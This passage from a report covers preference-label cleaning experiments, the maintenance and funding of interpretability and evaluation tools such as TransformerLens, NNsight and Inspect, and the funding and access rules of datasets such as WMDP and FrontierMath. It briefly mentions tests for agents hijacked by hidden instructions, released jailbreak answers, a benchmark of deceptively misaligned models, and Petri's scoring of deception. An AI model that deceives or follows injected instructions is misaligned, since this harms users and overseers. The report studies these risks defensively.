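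| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: remove the pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: swap the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest reward gaps: swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six disagree: swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| More than half of the six disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
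| More than half disagree: swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the prompts with the most topic tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep prompts that add new topic tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prompt helps too little or too much: remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Low gap in prompt help between the two answers: remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Low gap in prompt help: swap | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

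Cleaning raised the score in only 22 of the 52 cases. Only one method helped on all four datasets. It removed a pair when at least four of six outside reward models disagreed with its label. Its gains were large on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but small on the other two.

Removing pairs worked much better than swapping labels. Removal methods beat no cleaning in 19 of 32 cases, and swapping methods did in 3 of 20. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Swapping the label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

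They also looked at why the vote did better than GPT-4o alone. The two often differed on pairs whose answers were about equally good or bad. If both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one and had a roughly even chance of agreeing with the label, in which case the pair stayed in the dataset. The six reward models tended to split on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Yeh and Li estimate that checking all of HH-RLHF with GPT-4o costs about $350. The majority vote takes less than six hours on four powerful GPUs. A dataset's maker could run either one and release the cleaned version, saving every later user from repeating the work.

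The two methods based on topic tags kept only 6,000 prompts from each dataset. For HH-RLHF this is roughly 4% of the data, yet both models trained on these subsets scored higher than the one trained on the full dataset. By this measure, most of the pairs in a large public dataset add little, so producing more of the same kind would be a poor way to relieve any shortage.

### Where cleaning failed

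The majority vote also improved the reward score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. In one of the two exceptions, which used an algorithm called CPO on HelpSteer2, cleaning cut the score sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. Yet when GPT-4o compared answers from the models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, it judged that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 70.5% of the time, so at least one of these measures must be a poor guide to which model was better.

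Ties count in the cleaned model's favour, which is part of the problem. If two equally good models tie on 40% of prompts, each wins or ties on 70% of them. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaned models won or tied at least 58% of comparisons, although ten had lower reward scores than the uncleaned model.

Yeh and Li also tried the majority vote on five base models with DPO. It raised the reward score for all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. It lowered the score for three of the five on HelpSteer2 and for two on UltraFeedback. When a different reward model scored the Llama 3 8B results on UltraFeedback, none of the 13 methods beat leaving the data alone.

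This pattern is unexpected given Pan and her colleagues' noise estimates, since Cleanlab flagged only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset where the majority vote helped most. However, the two groups may have used different labels. For that dataset, Pan and her colleagues used ratings of harm severity in their training experiments, while Yeh and Li used preferences between answers.

Some results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strict rule scored 3.27, far below both no cleaning and the majority rule. The strict rule removes only pairs that all six reward models reject, and the majority rule removes all of those pairs too, so one might expect the strict rule's score to fall between the other two. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps cut the score from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing 20% gave 6.53. These swings suggest that chance in training has a large effect,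 and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how large.

Two design choices also make the gains harder to interpret. For methods that remove or swap a fixed share of pairs, Yeh and Li reported whichever share from 10% to 40% gave the best result, which favours those methods. They didn't compare cleaning with removing the same number of pairs at random, so it is unclear how much of a gain came from removing bad pairs and how much from training on fewer pairs.

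### What carries over to alignment work

Developers can learn most from the flipping experiments about accidental clicks and careless annotators, and much less about mistakes that many people share. SelectiveRM looks for labels that clash with those of similar answers, but when people share a mistake, the labels of similar answers agree. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when errors follow a systematic pattern.

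Most of the tests also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Im and Li's results suggest that models with better internal representations tolerate randomly flipped labels more easily, so today's largest models may tolerate more noise than the tested models did. There is less reason to expect them to resist a consistent error, because a more capable model might learn it more precisely.

The scores are a further problem because most of them are another model's ratings of the answers. The majority vote removes pairs that a committee of reward models votes against, and a reward model then grades the result. One of the two reward models that Yeh and Li used to double-check the scores came from the same developer and model family as a committee member. Cleaning could therefore raise a score by training the chat model to write the kind of answers the committee rates highly.

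Changing the judge can shrink an apparent gain. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PLC-DPO and compared it with ordinary DPO on the 80-question test. The PLC-DPO model won 76.9% of comparisons with a reward model as the judge, but 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

Unlike the other groups, Pan and colleagues tested whether a better reward model leads to safer behaviour. They used their reward models to train two chat models, then tried to make each produce harmful answers. SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 72.7% to 74.5% for one model and from 95.3% to 96.5% for the other. The biggest gain on any of three tests was about five points. These gains are modest given how much better the reward model had become at predicting labels, and they depend on using another language model to classify answers as safe.

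Yeh and Li had no pairs with verified labels, so they couldn't measure how many wrong labels each cleaning method caught or how many correct ones it threw away. They recommend building a curated benchmark in which people have verified at least some of the labels.

The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about 100 errors, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about eight points. Three specialists who each spent ten minutes on every pair would need about 500 hours in total.

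## Case histories of shared alignment software

Research code such as Yeh and Li's needs upkeep, and so do the programs researchers use to look inside a model or test its behavior. Whether this alignment software lags behind general machine-learning libraries depends on what one measures.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from a model's release to a version of the library that runs it correctly | A library can load a model and still compute the wrong values |
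| Largest model | The biggest model that works with all the library's features | The limit may be the user's hardware |
| Paid maintainers | How many there are, and how long their money will last | Volunteers may do much of the work |
| Test coverage | The share of the code that automatic tests run | Running a line of code doesn't prove that its result is right |
| Users | Downloads, dependent projects, or stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) | People star projects they never use |

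A month's delay does more harm when it holds up 500 researchers rather than five, though the number of users isn't a sign of lag.

### What TransformerLens does

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free library for studying the insides of language models, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. In the library's accompanying note, he recalls being extremely frustrated by the public tools he found as an independent researcher. There was excellent software for using and training models, but very little for understanding how they work. Anthropic had a good internal tool called Garcon, whose interface heavily inspired TransformerLens's core features, so the library started as a public equivalent of a private tool.

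Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a prompt. TransformerLens lets researchers save these activations or change them while the model is running. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher can save the activations from the Colosseum prompt, then rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with the saved activations swapped in at one layer. If the model now answers "Rome", that layer's activations carried the information about the city. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model retrieves the fact and where it only passes the answer along.

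An ordinary chat interface doesn't allow any of this. The researcher needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or at least a service that runs experiments on them.

### Why new models arrived late

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes adding new models as the biggest problem with the library's first two versions. Larson, a software engineer, became the library's main maintainer in February 2026. Most open models come with code for Transformers, a general library from the company Hugging Face. TransformerLens contributors rewrote every kind of model to fit one standard design instead of using that code, so that an experiment written for one model would work on all the others.

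The cost was that each new kind of model took a lot of work, and any difference between the rewritten version and the original could introduce a mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice. Many models keep track of word order, for example, by rotating pairs of numbers. A word at position *p* turns pair number *i* through an angle, in radians, of

p × b^(−2i/d)

where *d* is how many numbers the model rotates and *b* is a constant that its developers chose. Suppose they chose 500,000 but the rewritten version uses 10,000. For the pair halfway along the list, a word at position 100 should turn through 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. It turns through a full radian instead, about 57 degrees. The program still runs, and the model may still write passable sentences, so a researcher could spend weeks explaining behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

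Something similar happened with Meta's Llama models. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 corrected this constant for the Llama 3.1 series. Version 2.9 brought several models closer to how they behave in Hugging Face's library and stopped one family from producing "weird outputs" under a common setting. Version 2.15 fixed compatibility with Llama 3.3, but Llama's rotations needed another repair straight afterwards. Measuring only the time until a model first loads would miss all these problems.

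Delays also depended on whether anyone was reviewing contributions. Bryce Meyer, another software engineer, became the main maintainer in April 2024, working part-time. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports that many proposed changes had long been waiting for a reply. In his first month, he and other contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people. These added support for Mixtral, a model then about four months old, and Llama 3, released that same month. So with an active maintainer, even the old design could sometimes keep up with new models.

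Testing was weaker. Meyer wrote that quite a few parts of the code had no tests. Automatic tests checked the smaller models in each family, but even the smallest Llama had 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), which made it awkward to load every time someone changed the code. He suggested testing on a tiny version with random parameters instead. This can work because two programs that do the same arithmetic should give the same output whatever the parameters are. However, a test on a few words could miss an error that grows with the length of the text.

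### Wrapping the original model

In 2024, Meyer listed several possible remedies and thought it very likely that none would turn out to be the solution, but one of them did, a general wrapper for Hugging Face models. TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, wraps the original model without changing it and adds an adapter, a short description of where the model's parts are. The adapter might record which part of one company's code does the same job as the part named "attention" in another company's code. TransformerLens then attaches the same standard access points to every model.

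The new system launched with support for 48 architectures (basic model designs) and about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen families, and Meyer later put the number of models in version 2 at 200. The number of architectures had therefore about doubled, while the number of models had grown 45-fold. The number of architectures is the better measure of progress, because most of the 9,000 models are variants of a few designs, such as Llama models that other people have trained further. By June 2026, the system supported more than 50 architectures.

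Some old experiments don't carry over unchanged to the wrapper. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens simplified a model's weights when it loaded them. Suppose one step multiplies a value of 5 by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3. The old library could combine the two steps into a single multiplication by 6. Both versions produce 30, but the value between the steps would be 10 in the original model and 5 in the simplified one. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Someone who repeats a 2023 experiment without that mode could get different intermediate values and wrongly conclude that the earlier result was a mistake.

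At launch, the new loader didn't yet support the old one's option for splitting a large model across several graphics processors (GPUs). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than one typical GPU can hold. Larson expected Hugging Face's own code to handle much of this and planned to test and document it within three months. He also described support for Mamba, a newer alternative to the standard language model design, as a rough proof of concept.

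Wrapping also makes TransformerLens more dependent on Hugging Face, since an adapter may stop working if the company reorganises its code. But when someone fixes the original model, TransformerLens gets the fix without its maintainers having to copy it by hand.

### Two months' pay at a time

The Long-Term Future Fund lists a $50,000 grant to Meyer in August 2023 for open-source interpretability software, about eight months before he took over TransformerLens. When he took over, he hoped to work on it full-time for at least a year.

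In 2025 Meyer sought funding on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his work on the wrapper and $3,000 for Fabian Degen, the student who later surveyed researchers about the tools they want. The full goal of $30,000 would let Meyer maintain the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit, but said he no longer worked on it and had no financial interest in it.

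A supporter of the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The full funding goal came to about $60 per repository. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, the work would break even by saving each project one hour. Many of the 500 were probably inactive, but if only 50 were still in use, the work would need to save each of them ten hours, which a researcher could easily lose to one wrong constant in a model.

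This comes closer to showing under-supply than a comparison of staff sizes does. The likely benefit to all users was well above the cost, yet the maintainer had to ask for two months' pay. Donors did meet the need once someone had described it to them. According to a later update on the appeal, full-time development had funding through the end of the year. Meyer had expected to start beta testing within the two months, and the update dates the finished version to April 2026.

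By then Meyer had stepped back, for reasons that Larson's announcement doesn't give. Larson took over in February 2026, soon after the period the appeal covered. The handover went well partly because the two had worked together in an earlier job, and a project with one main maintainer can't count on having a former colleague ready to take over. Larson had followed the redesign since the summer, contributed since the autumn, and finished it with Meyer's help. The library's introduction still named both as maintainers in June.

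### NNsight and a shared computing service

NNsight does much the same job as TransformerLens but has far more funding. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that lets researchers experiment on the insides of large open models. At the 2025 rate of $5,000 a month, that would have paid Meyer for 150 years. But NDIF has to pay for computing as well as programming. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract, notes that most studies of artificial neural networks use small models because researchers lack the computing power for large ones.

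A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, a library that extends PyTorch. According to *NNsight and NDIF*, the software turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", a list of operations separate from the program running the model. It sends the graph to NDIF, a service that already has the model loaded. NDIF runs the prompt, makes the requested changes and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. Several people can therefore share one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run.

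NDIF's hardware limits the size of the models it can run. The NDIF site lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 405 billion parameters would fit, since it needs about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 gigabytes, so it would have to be compressed to fit.

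Computing time, unlike the software, isn't a public good, because a GPU running one person's experiment can't run another's at the same time. NDIF offers free access, so if demand grows, it will have to make people wait, limit each person's use, or buy more machines. Long-term funding therefore matters even more for NDIF than for a software library.

NNsight avoided the delays that held up TransformerLens because its developers never rewrote the models. The project's *NNsight and NDIF* page lists compatibility with custom architectures among its main features. But researchers usually have to refer to each model's parts by the names that model's developers chose, so an experiment on one model may need changes before it works on another. TransformerLens offered uniform names but was slow to update, and version 3.0 is an attempt to keep the uniform names while making updates faster.

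Even with funding, NNsight kept changing. In February 2025 NDIF moved its hosted models to version 0.4, and users had to update their own copies of NNsight before they could run remote experiments. In June the team released a preview of version 0.5, which let people put ordinary code inside an experiment and made mistakes easier to trace. Users had asked for these improvements, but the changes meant that someone returning to a project after six months might have had to revise it.

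### Neuronpedia's route from a game

Neuronpedia is a website for looking up what researchers have found inside models. Much of its content comes from sparse autoencoders, programs that separate a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A user might look up a feature, find that it responds to text about medical advice, and read the passages that activate it most strongly.

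Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and received its first $2,500 in July 2023. Manifund later reported, in an appeal for its grant programme, that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using it and that several larger donors had gone on to support it. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, also received $25,000 in July 2023 for six months' work. He used the money to release SAE Lens, a library for sparse autoencoders, and has since become head of model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing how a model's features lead to an answer, and Neuronpedia displays the results.

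Manifund chose these grants as examples of its successes, so they can't show how often a small grant produces a lasting tool. They do show that two well-known companies came to use software that charitable donors paid for, as the economic argument would predict. But the donors also learned what was useful without having to specify it in advance. Neuronpedia was a game in 2023, and its funders would have had no reason then to plan for what it became.

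### Evaluation software

The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models. A team that wants to test a model for flattery can write its own questions and scoring rule, then use Inspect to send the questions, store the answers and retry failed requests. The institute also runs Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, with the British non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute.

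Inspect fits the prediction that supply improves when one payer acts for everyone. The institute needs the software for its own work, and a government can treat the benefits to outside researchers as a reason to release it. Organisations can also add tests to a shared collection, so no group has to write them all.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a different kind of test. A researcher describes a situation, such as an AI assistant working at a company that is hiding a safety problem. One language model plays the users and supplies made-up documents and tools, and the model under test responds. Another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Petri runs on Inspect, so Anthropic didn't have to build all the underlying software itself. Like the models with planted faults, Petri was probably something Anthropic wanted for its own audits.

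Both tools count against any general claim that alignment software trails far behind. They are also easier to keep current than TransformerLens. An evaluation framework sends text to a model and reads the reply, and many companies accept requests in nearly the same format, so adding a model can take only a few lines of code, or sometimes just the model's name. The framework works equally well when the weights are secret. A library that edits activations has to handle every difference in how models work inside. Inspect's ability to keep up is therefore only partial evidence for government funding.

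### Set against general libraries

Trendshift, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists Hugging Face's Transformers with about 169,300 stars and 3,832 contributors in autumn 2026. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, a listing with activity up to May 2026, shows 951 stars for NNsight. Transformers had about 178 times as many stars and was gaining about 50 a day, enough to match NNsight's total in about 19 days. The counts are a few months apart, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

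| In 2026 | TransformerLens | NNsight and NDIF | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Studying models through uniform access points | Studying models locally or on shared machines | Running and training models |
| Supporting a new design | Someone writes an adapter | NNsight can use custom designs; NDIF must host the model for remote use | Someone adds the model's code |
| Large models | Splitting across GPUs not yet carried over at the April launch | 32 GPUs for shared use | Can split a model across GPUs |
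| People | Two named maintainers, plus contributors | A team led from Northeastern | 3,832 contributors |
| Signs of use | Over 500 dependent repositories in 2025 | 951 stars for NNsight | About 169,300 stars |

The count of 3,832 contributors includes anyone who corrected a single spelling mistake in 2021, so it overstates the number of maintainers. Even so, the difference in scale is far too large to be explained by how contributors are counted.

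TRL, another Hugging Face library, trains language models with methods that include direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. An alignment researcher can use it to train a model on better labels, and a company can use it to make a chatbot more popular. Researchers who study preference training get a well-supported tool for free because many other people want it too. Because TRL has a broad range of uses, improving it can also help people build dangerous capabilities.

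Alignment software can therefore complement general libraries rather than compete with them. NNsight extends PyTorch, and TransformerLens now wraps models from Transformers. Alignment groups can rely on general libraries for basic operations such as matrix multiplication and write only the small amount of specialized code that general users have no reason to build.

### Which explanations fit

A smaller audience explains much of the difference in staffing, but not why TransformerLens had trouble with new models. NNsight is also a tool for specialists, and it could use those models as they were. TransformerLens had trouble because its developers chose a uniform design, which made sense when researchers studied a few small models such as GPT-2 but required a lot of work as the number of model designs grew.

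Short grants can help explain why changing the design took so long. Suppose rewriting a model takes 60 hours, writing an adapter takes 10 and building the new system takes 2,000. The new system saves 50 hours per architecture, so maintainers recover the time spent building it only after 40 architectures. Someone with two months' pay, or about 350 hours, could add five models the old way or finish less than a fifth of the new system. Adding models gives donors something to see before the next appeal. Meyer took on the new system anyway, which is some evidence that maintainers don't always follow these incentives.

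Funders may also find upkeep hard to judge. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a disagreement at the Long-Term Future Fund over a $99,330 grant to build and maintain websites that AI safety researchers and newcomers use. One fund manager supported the grant partly because good infrastructure often helps many people in ways that are hard to trace. Two others who examined it closely weren't convinced that it met the fund's standard, and it passed only after a vote. The benefits of repairing a software library are just as hard to trace, although these websites aren't research software.

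The same fund decided to be stricter about interpretability grants because the subject had become less neglected elsewhere. That may have been reasonable for research grants, but as the number of interpretability researchers grows, more people depend on the shared tools. The case for paying a maintainer can therefore get stronger even as funding another researcher becomes harder to justify.

Having a product to sell alongside the software seems to help, but it isn't essential. Hugging Face sells services alongside Transformers, while TransformerLens, NDIF and Inspect have nothing comparable to sell. But governments paid for NDIF and Inspect, and a government can support a project for years without expecting sales.

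Changing research methods add to maintainers' work even when funding is adequate. TransformerLens added built-in support for sparse autoencoders in the spring of 2024 and removed it in version 2.0, when Meyer directed users to Bloom's separate library. General-purpose libraries change too, but they have more people to handle the consequences. Maintainers of small alignment tools must also respond to changes in other software. TransformerLens 2.9.1, for example, was released only to handle a change in another package.

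Access to model internals is a different obstacle, because even a well-maintained public library can't open a model whose weights are secret. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to study and modify a large model without holding its weights. In principle, a company could offer outsiders the same kind of access to a private model. It would have to prevent them from reconstructing the model from the numbers they received or using the access to remove its safeguards, and it would gain little commercially.

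Maintenance may be getting faster. Larson is working on a tool that has Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the first version of an adapter from a model's published code. The version 3.0 test suite compares each adapter's output with the original model's, which would catch many of the errors that once went unnoticed. Someone still has to decide whether a small difference matters, and the main test suite doesn't yet cover designs such as Mamba. But if an adapter takes an hour instead of a week, one part-time maintainer could keep up with far more models than Meyer could in 2024.

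The Long-Term Future Fund, which made Meyer's 2023 grant, is closing. Its managers announced the closure in August 2026, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, launched a successor the same day with about $1 million to start. The new fund mainly supports early-stage projects, typically with grants below $150,000. Meyer's request would have been well under that limit, but a library that researchers have relied on since 2022 is no longer an early-stage project. Its maintainers may therefore find it easier to get money for a new feature than for keeping the existing ones working.

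## Records of funding and access: who pays and who may use the data

Funders of datasets, like funders of software, mostly pay for something new. One example is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model knows things that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. WMDP received $190,000 in January 2024 through Manifund, the site that later hosted the appeal for TransformerLens, and its funder published the details.

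The WMDP benchmark project had asked for $280,000 on Manifund, which gives budgets to regrantors, who choose projects to support. Only $190,000 remained for all the regrantors, according to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. The money was for consultants and contractors to produce the questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 3,668 questions, so $190,000 works out at about $52 each. The full cost was probably higher. Scale AI and more than twenty institutions, consultants and companies took part, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the grant may not have covered all their time.

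Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor behind the grant, disclosed that he would help advise the project, and he is one of the paper's authors. Someone that close to the work can judge a budget quickly but isn't neutral about whether the dataset deserves the money. Manifund defends regranting by arguing that specialists notice good projects a professional grantmaker would miss. This grant seems to have been a good choice. Governments and big laboratories had kept their tests of dangerous knowledge private, which limited outside research. Manifund now describes WMDP as the standard test for work on unlearning (making a model forget things). Manifund is praising its own grant, but the UK government's collection of ready-made tests also includes the questions, as Inspect Evals' *WMDP* describes.

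The grant covered data collection but not upkeep. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 11 open issues in WMDP's own code repository, which had then gone about a year without a change. Questions need less maintenance than software. People can also use them through Inspect Evals, a code collection that a government institute helps run, so taxpayers now pay for part of the upkeep of a dataset that a donor funded.

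Recorded payments for other shared resources vary widely. The table includes SafeBench, a prize competition for safety benchmarks.

| Resource | Who paid | Recorded amount | New work or upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | A Manifund regrantor | $190,000 | New questions |
| SafeBench's eight winners | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder | $250,000 | Prizes for new benchmarks |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI | Not published | 300 new problems, then harder ones |
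| NDIF | US National Science Foundation | $9 million | A new service and its running costs |
| TransformerLens, 2025 | Neel Nanda | $10,000 | Two months of redesign |

Total world spending on alignment data can't be worked out from these sums, because companies rarely publish what they spend. A large laboratory could spend many times WMDP's grant on private preference data without outsiders knowing. FrontierMath's contributors reportedly received roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem, so writing 300 problems might have cost $90,000 to $300,000, excluding the cost of Epoch AI's staff, the reviewers and later corrections.

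Grant lists also leave out rejected proposals, so they can't show whether good dataset proposals failed for lack of money. Ten such failures would be strong evidence of under-supply. WMDP's page is unusual in showing both the amount requested and the amount paid. The researchers received $90,000 less than they requested and still finished the dataset, though the records don't show whether someone else made up the difference or they bought fewer questions.

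### Paying before the work

An ordinary grant funds a convincing plan before the work is done, so people without savings or a large employer can take it on. WMDP's two research leads were a doctoral student and an undergraduate. The funder takes the risk that the result will be useless. One such risk, listed in WMDP's application, was that the consultants would write general biology and chemistry questions when the project needed knowledge that leads specifically towards weapons.

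Philanthropic funding has been available for data on misbehaviour, the subject that seems to have the fewest published datasets. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas*, a 2025 call for proposals, asked for inputs that lead a model to competently do something harmful without being told to. The funder described earlier examples as inputs a user might give by accident, but acknowledged that they were still somewhat artificial. A collection of such inputs would be close to a public dataset of alignment failures, but it would go out of date quickly because developers could train new models not to fail on them.

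Manifund gave away $2 million through 13 regrantors in 2025 and wants to raise up to $5 million for 2026. Its plan doesn't reserve any of this for datasets or upkeep, and each regrantor chooses what to support. This makes unusual datasets easier to fund, but maintainers have no reason to expect money next year. Chu and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks' code still ran, and they name short academic funding cycles as one reason upkeep is hard to sustain.

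A public institute can pay for upkeep over a longer period, as with Inspect, but it maintains the tests it needs for its own work. WMDP fits a government's interest in weapons and cyberattacks, while a dataset about flattery might go longer without a maintainer.

A dataset that a company pays for usually reflects what the company needs, but it can still benefit others. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, have both released preference data that anyone can download. When OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, however, it got ownership of the problems as well as a better test of its models.

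### Paying afterwards

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition accepted entries from March 2024 to February 2025, according to the center's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. Nearly 100 teams entered. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, according to the center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

An average entry could therefore expect about $2,500, and even a first prize was only about a quarter of WMDP's grant. These sums were too small to justify financing an expensive dataset in the hope of winning. The prizes mostly went to teams that had other money or another reason to do the work. The company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. They had already released it and presented it at a major conference in 2024, according to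 Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Government institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench, another first-prize winner.

When a prize rewards work that has already proved useful, the judges don't have to guess whether it will be. The competition's judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. The published criteria don't mention checking the labels or keeping the code running. Most of the eight winners test security or dangerous skills. Two of the five second prizes went to work closer to alignment. One measures how much a model knows about its own situation, and the other consists of 324 pairs of models in which one member of each pair is deceptively misaligned. Data and code for all eight winners are public, so the competition at least drew attention to shared resources, but it is unknown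 whether it led anyone to make one.

Holtman made his claim in a discussion about a more ambitious way of paying for work after it is done. The questioner was helping to build a market in impact certificates, where someone who plans a dataset sells a certificate to an investor to fund the work. A foundation later buys the certificate from the investor only if the dataset turns out to be valuable, so the investor carries the risk.

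Suppose a dataset costs $400,000 to make and has a 40% chance of proving useful. An investor breaks even on average only if the foundation will pay $1 million for a success. If the foundation might close or change its mind before paying, the investor needs the promised payment to be larger. Over many datasets, the foundation spends about as much as it would have spent on grants, but it doesn't have to predict which datasets will prove useful.

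Payments could also continue for as long as people use and trust the dataset. A foundation that paid a little every year would give the owner a reason to correct labels, which a single grant or prize doesn't.

The main difficulty is that investors can profit from funding harmful datasets. Suppose releasing a dataset is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $2 million of harm, for an average net harm of $500,000. If the foundation pays the investor $1 million in the good case and nobody charges the investor in the bad case, the investor expects to receive $500,000 and will back any such dataset that costs less than that. The questioner had seen this danger and wanted to make the market sensitive to long-term harm or abandon it.

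Holtman disliked the idea of using cryptocurrency markets to fix how resources are allocated, but thought a market rewarding progress on selected alignment benchmarks might be worth having. Such a market would pay people whose systems scored well, but not the people who built the benchmarks or corrected their answers, unless its rules gave them a share.

Impact certificates have little track record in this field. According to a timeline on Longterm Wiki, an online reference, the blogger Scott Alexander approached Manifund's founders in 2022 about running a grants programme through impact certificates, but the wiki marks the entry as unchecked. By 2023 Manifund was giving budgets to regrantors, and it paid for WMDP in advance. There seems to be no published case of impact certificates funding an alignment dataset.

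### Open files, files on request and secret tests

Whoever pays for a dataset also has to decide who may use it. Anyone can download WMDP, and its makers tried to make this safe by testing knowledge that comes before the dangerous steps. For instance, understanding reverse genetics isn't dangerous in itself, but some more dangerous work requires it. The questions can therefore measure something about a model's ability without teaching the reader to make a weapon. But they test that ability less directly, since a model could know the background without being able to do the harmful part.

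JailbreakBench has less protection. Its answers from successful attacks come without a warning or access control, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. They are valuable to researchers for checking a grader against real examples. They came from GPT-4 and older or smaller models, and a competent criminal could probably write a phishing email without them, so the harm from this release may be small. The same practice would be much riskier with answers from a model that can design a working cyberattack.

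If people must request access, the owner can ask who they are and what they plan to do, and keep a list of everyone with a copy. This would suit data containing harmful answers better than a warning would. But reviewing requests takes the owner time and may exclude an unknown student with a good idea. Restricting access also can't undo an earlier open release, because people keep the copies they have already made.

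A dataset's owner can set different access rules for different parts of it. The organisers of a 2026 competition in attacking AI models published the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. They gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. This let academics study real attacks and let companies fix their products before outsiders learned how to attack them.

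Access is most restricted for a held-out test set. Its owner or another custodian runs the test and publishes only the scores, so users can't report mistakes in the questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of which have wrong labels. If the test is public and 200 users each read 20 random items, noticing half the errors they see, then each user has a 1% chance of catching any given error, and together they miss about 13 of the 100. To match this, a private test would need about three paid reviewers who each read every item and also notice half the errors. At five minutes an item, that takes 250 hours in total. Public error reports improve a test only if its owner acts on them, and the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro didn't reply to the person who sent them error reports.

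### FrontierMath: when a test-taker owns the test

OpenAI owns much of FrontierMath, a mostly secret benchmark used to test models from OpenAI and other companies. Epoch AI needed substantial money to build the benchmark and approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owns them. It can read all of these problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

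The contract also prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December with a record score of about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI later accepted that it should have been more open with them.

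In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training its models on the FrontierMath problems. He added that laboratories benefit from an uncontaminated test, which is true, since a company that misjudges its model's ability will make bad decisions. But the same company also benefits from a record score when it announces a product. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and outsiders had no way to check whether it did.

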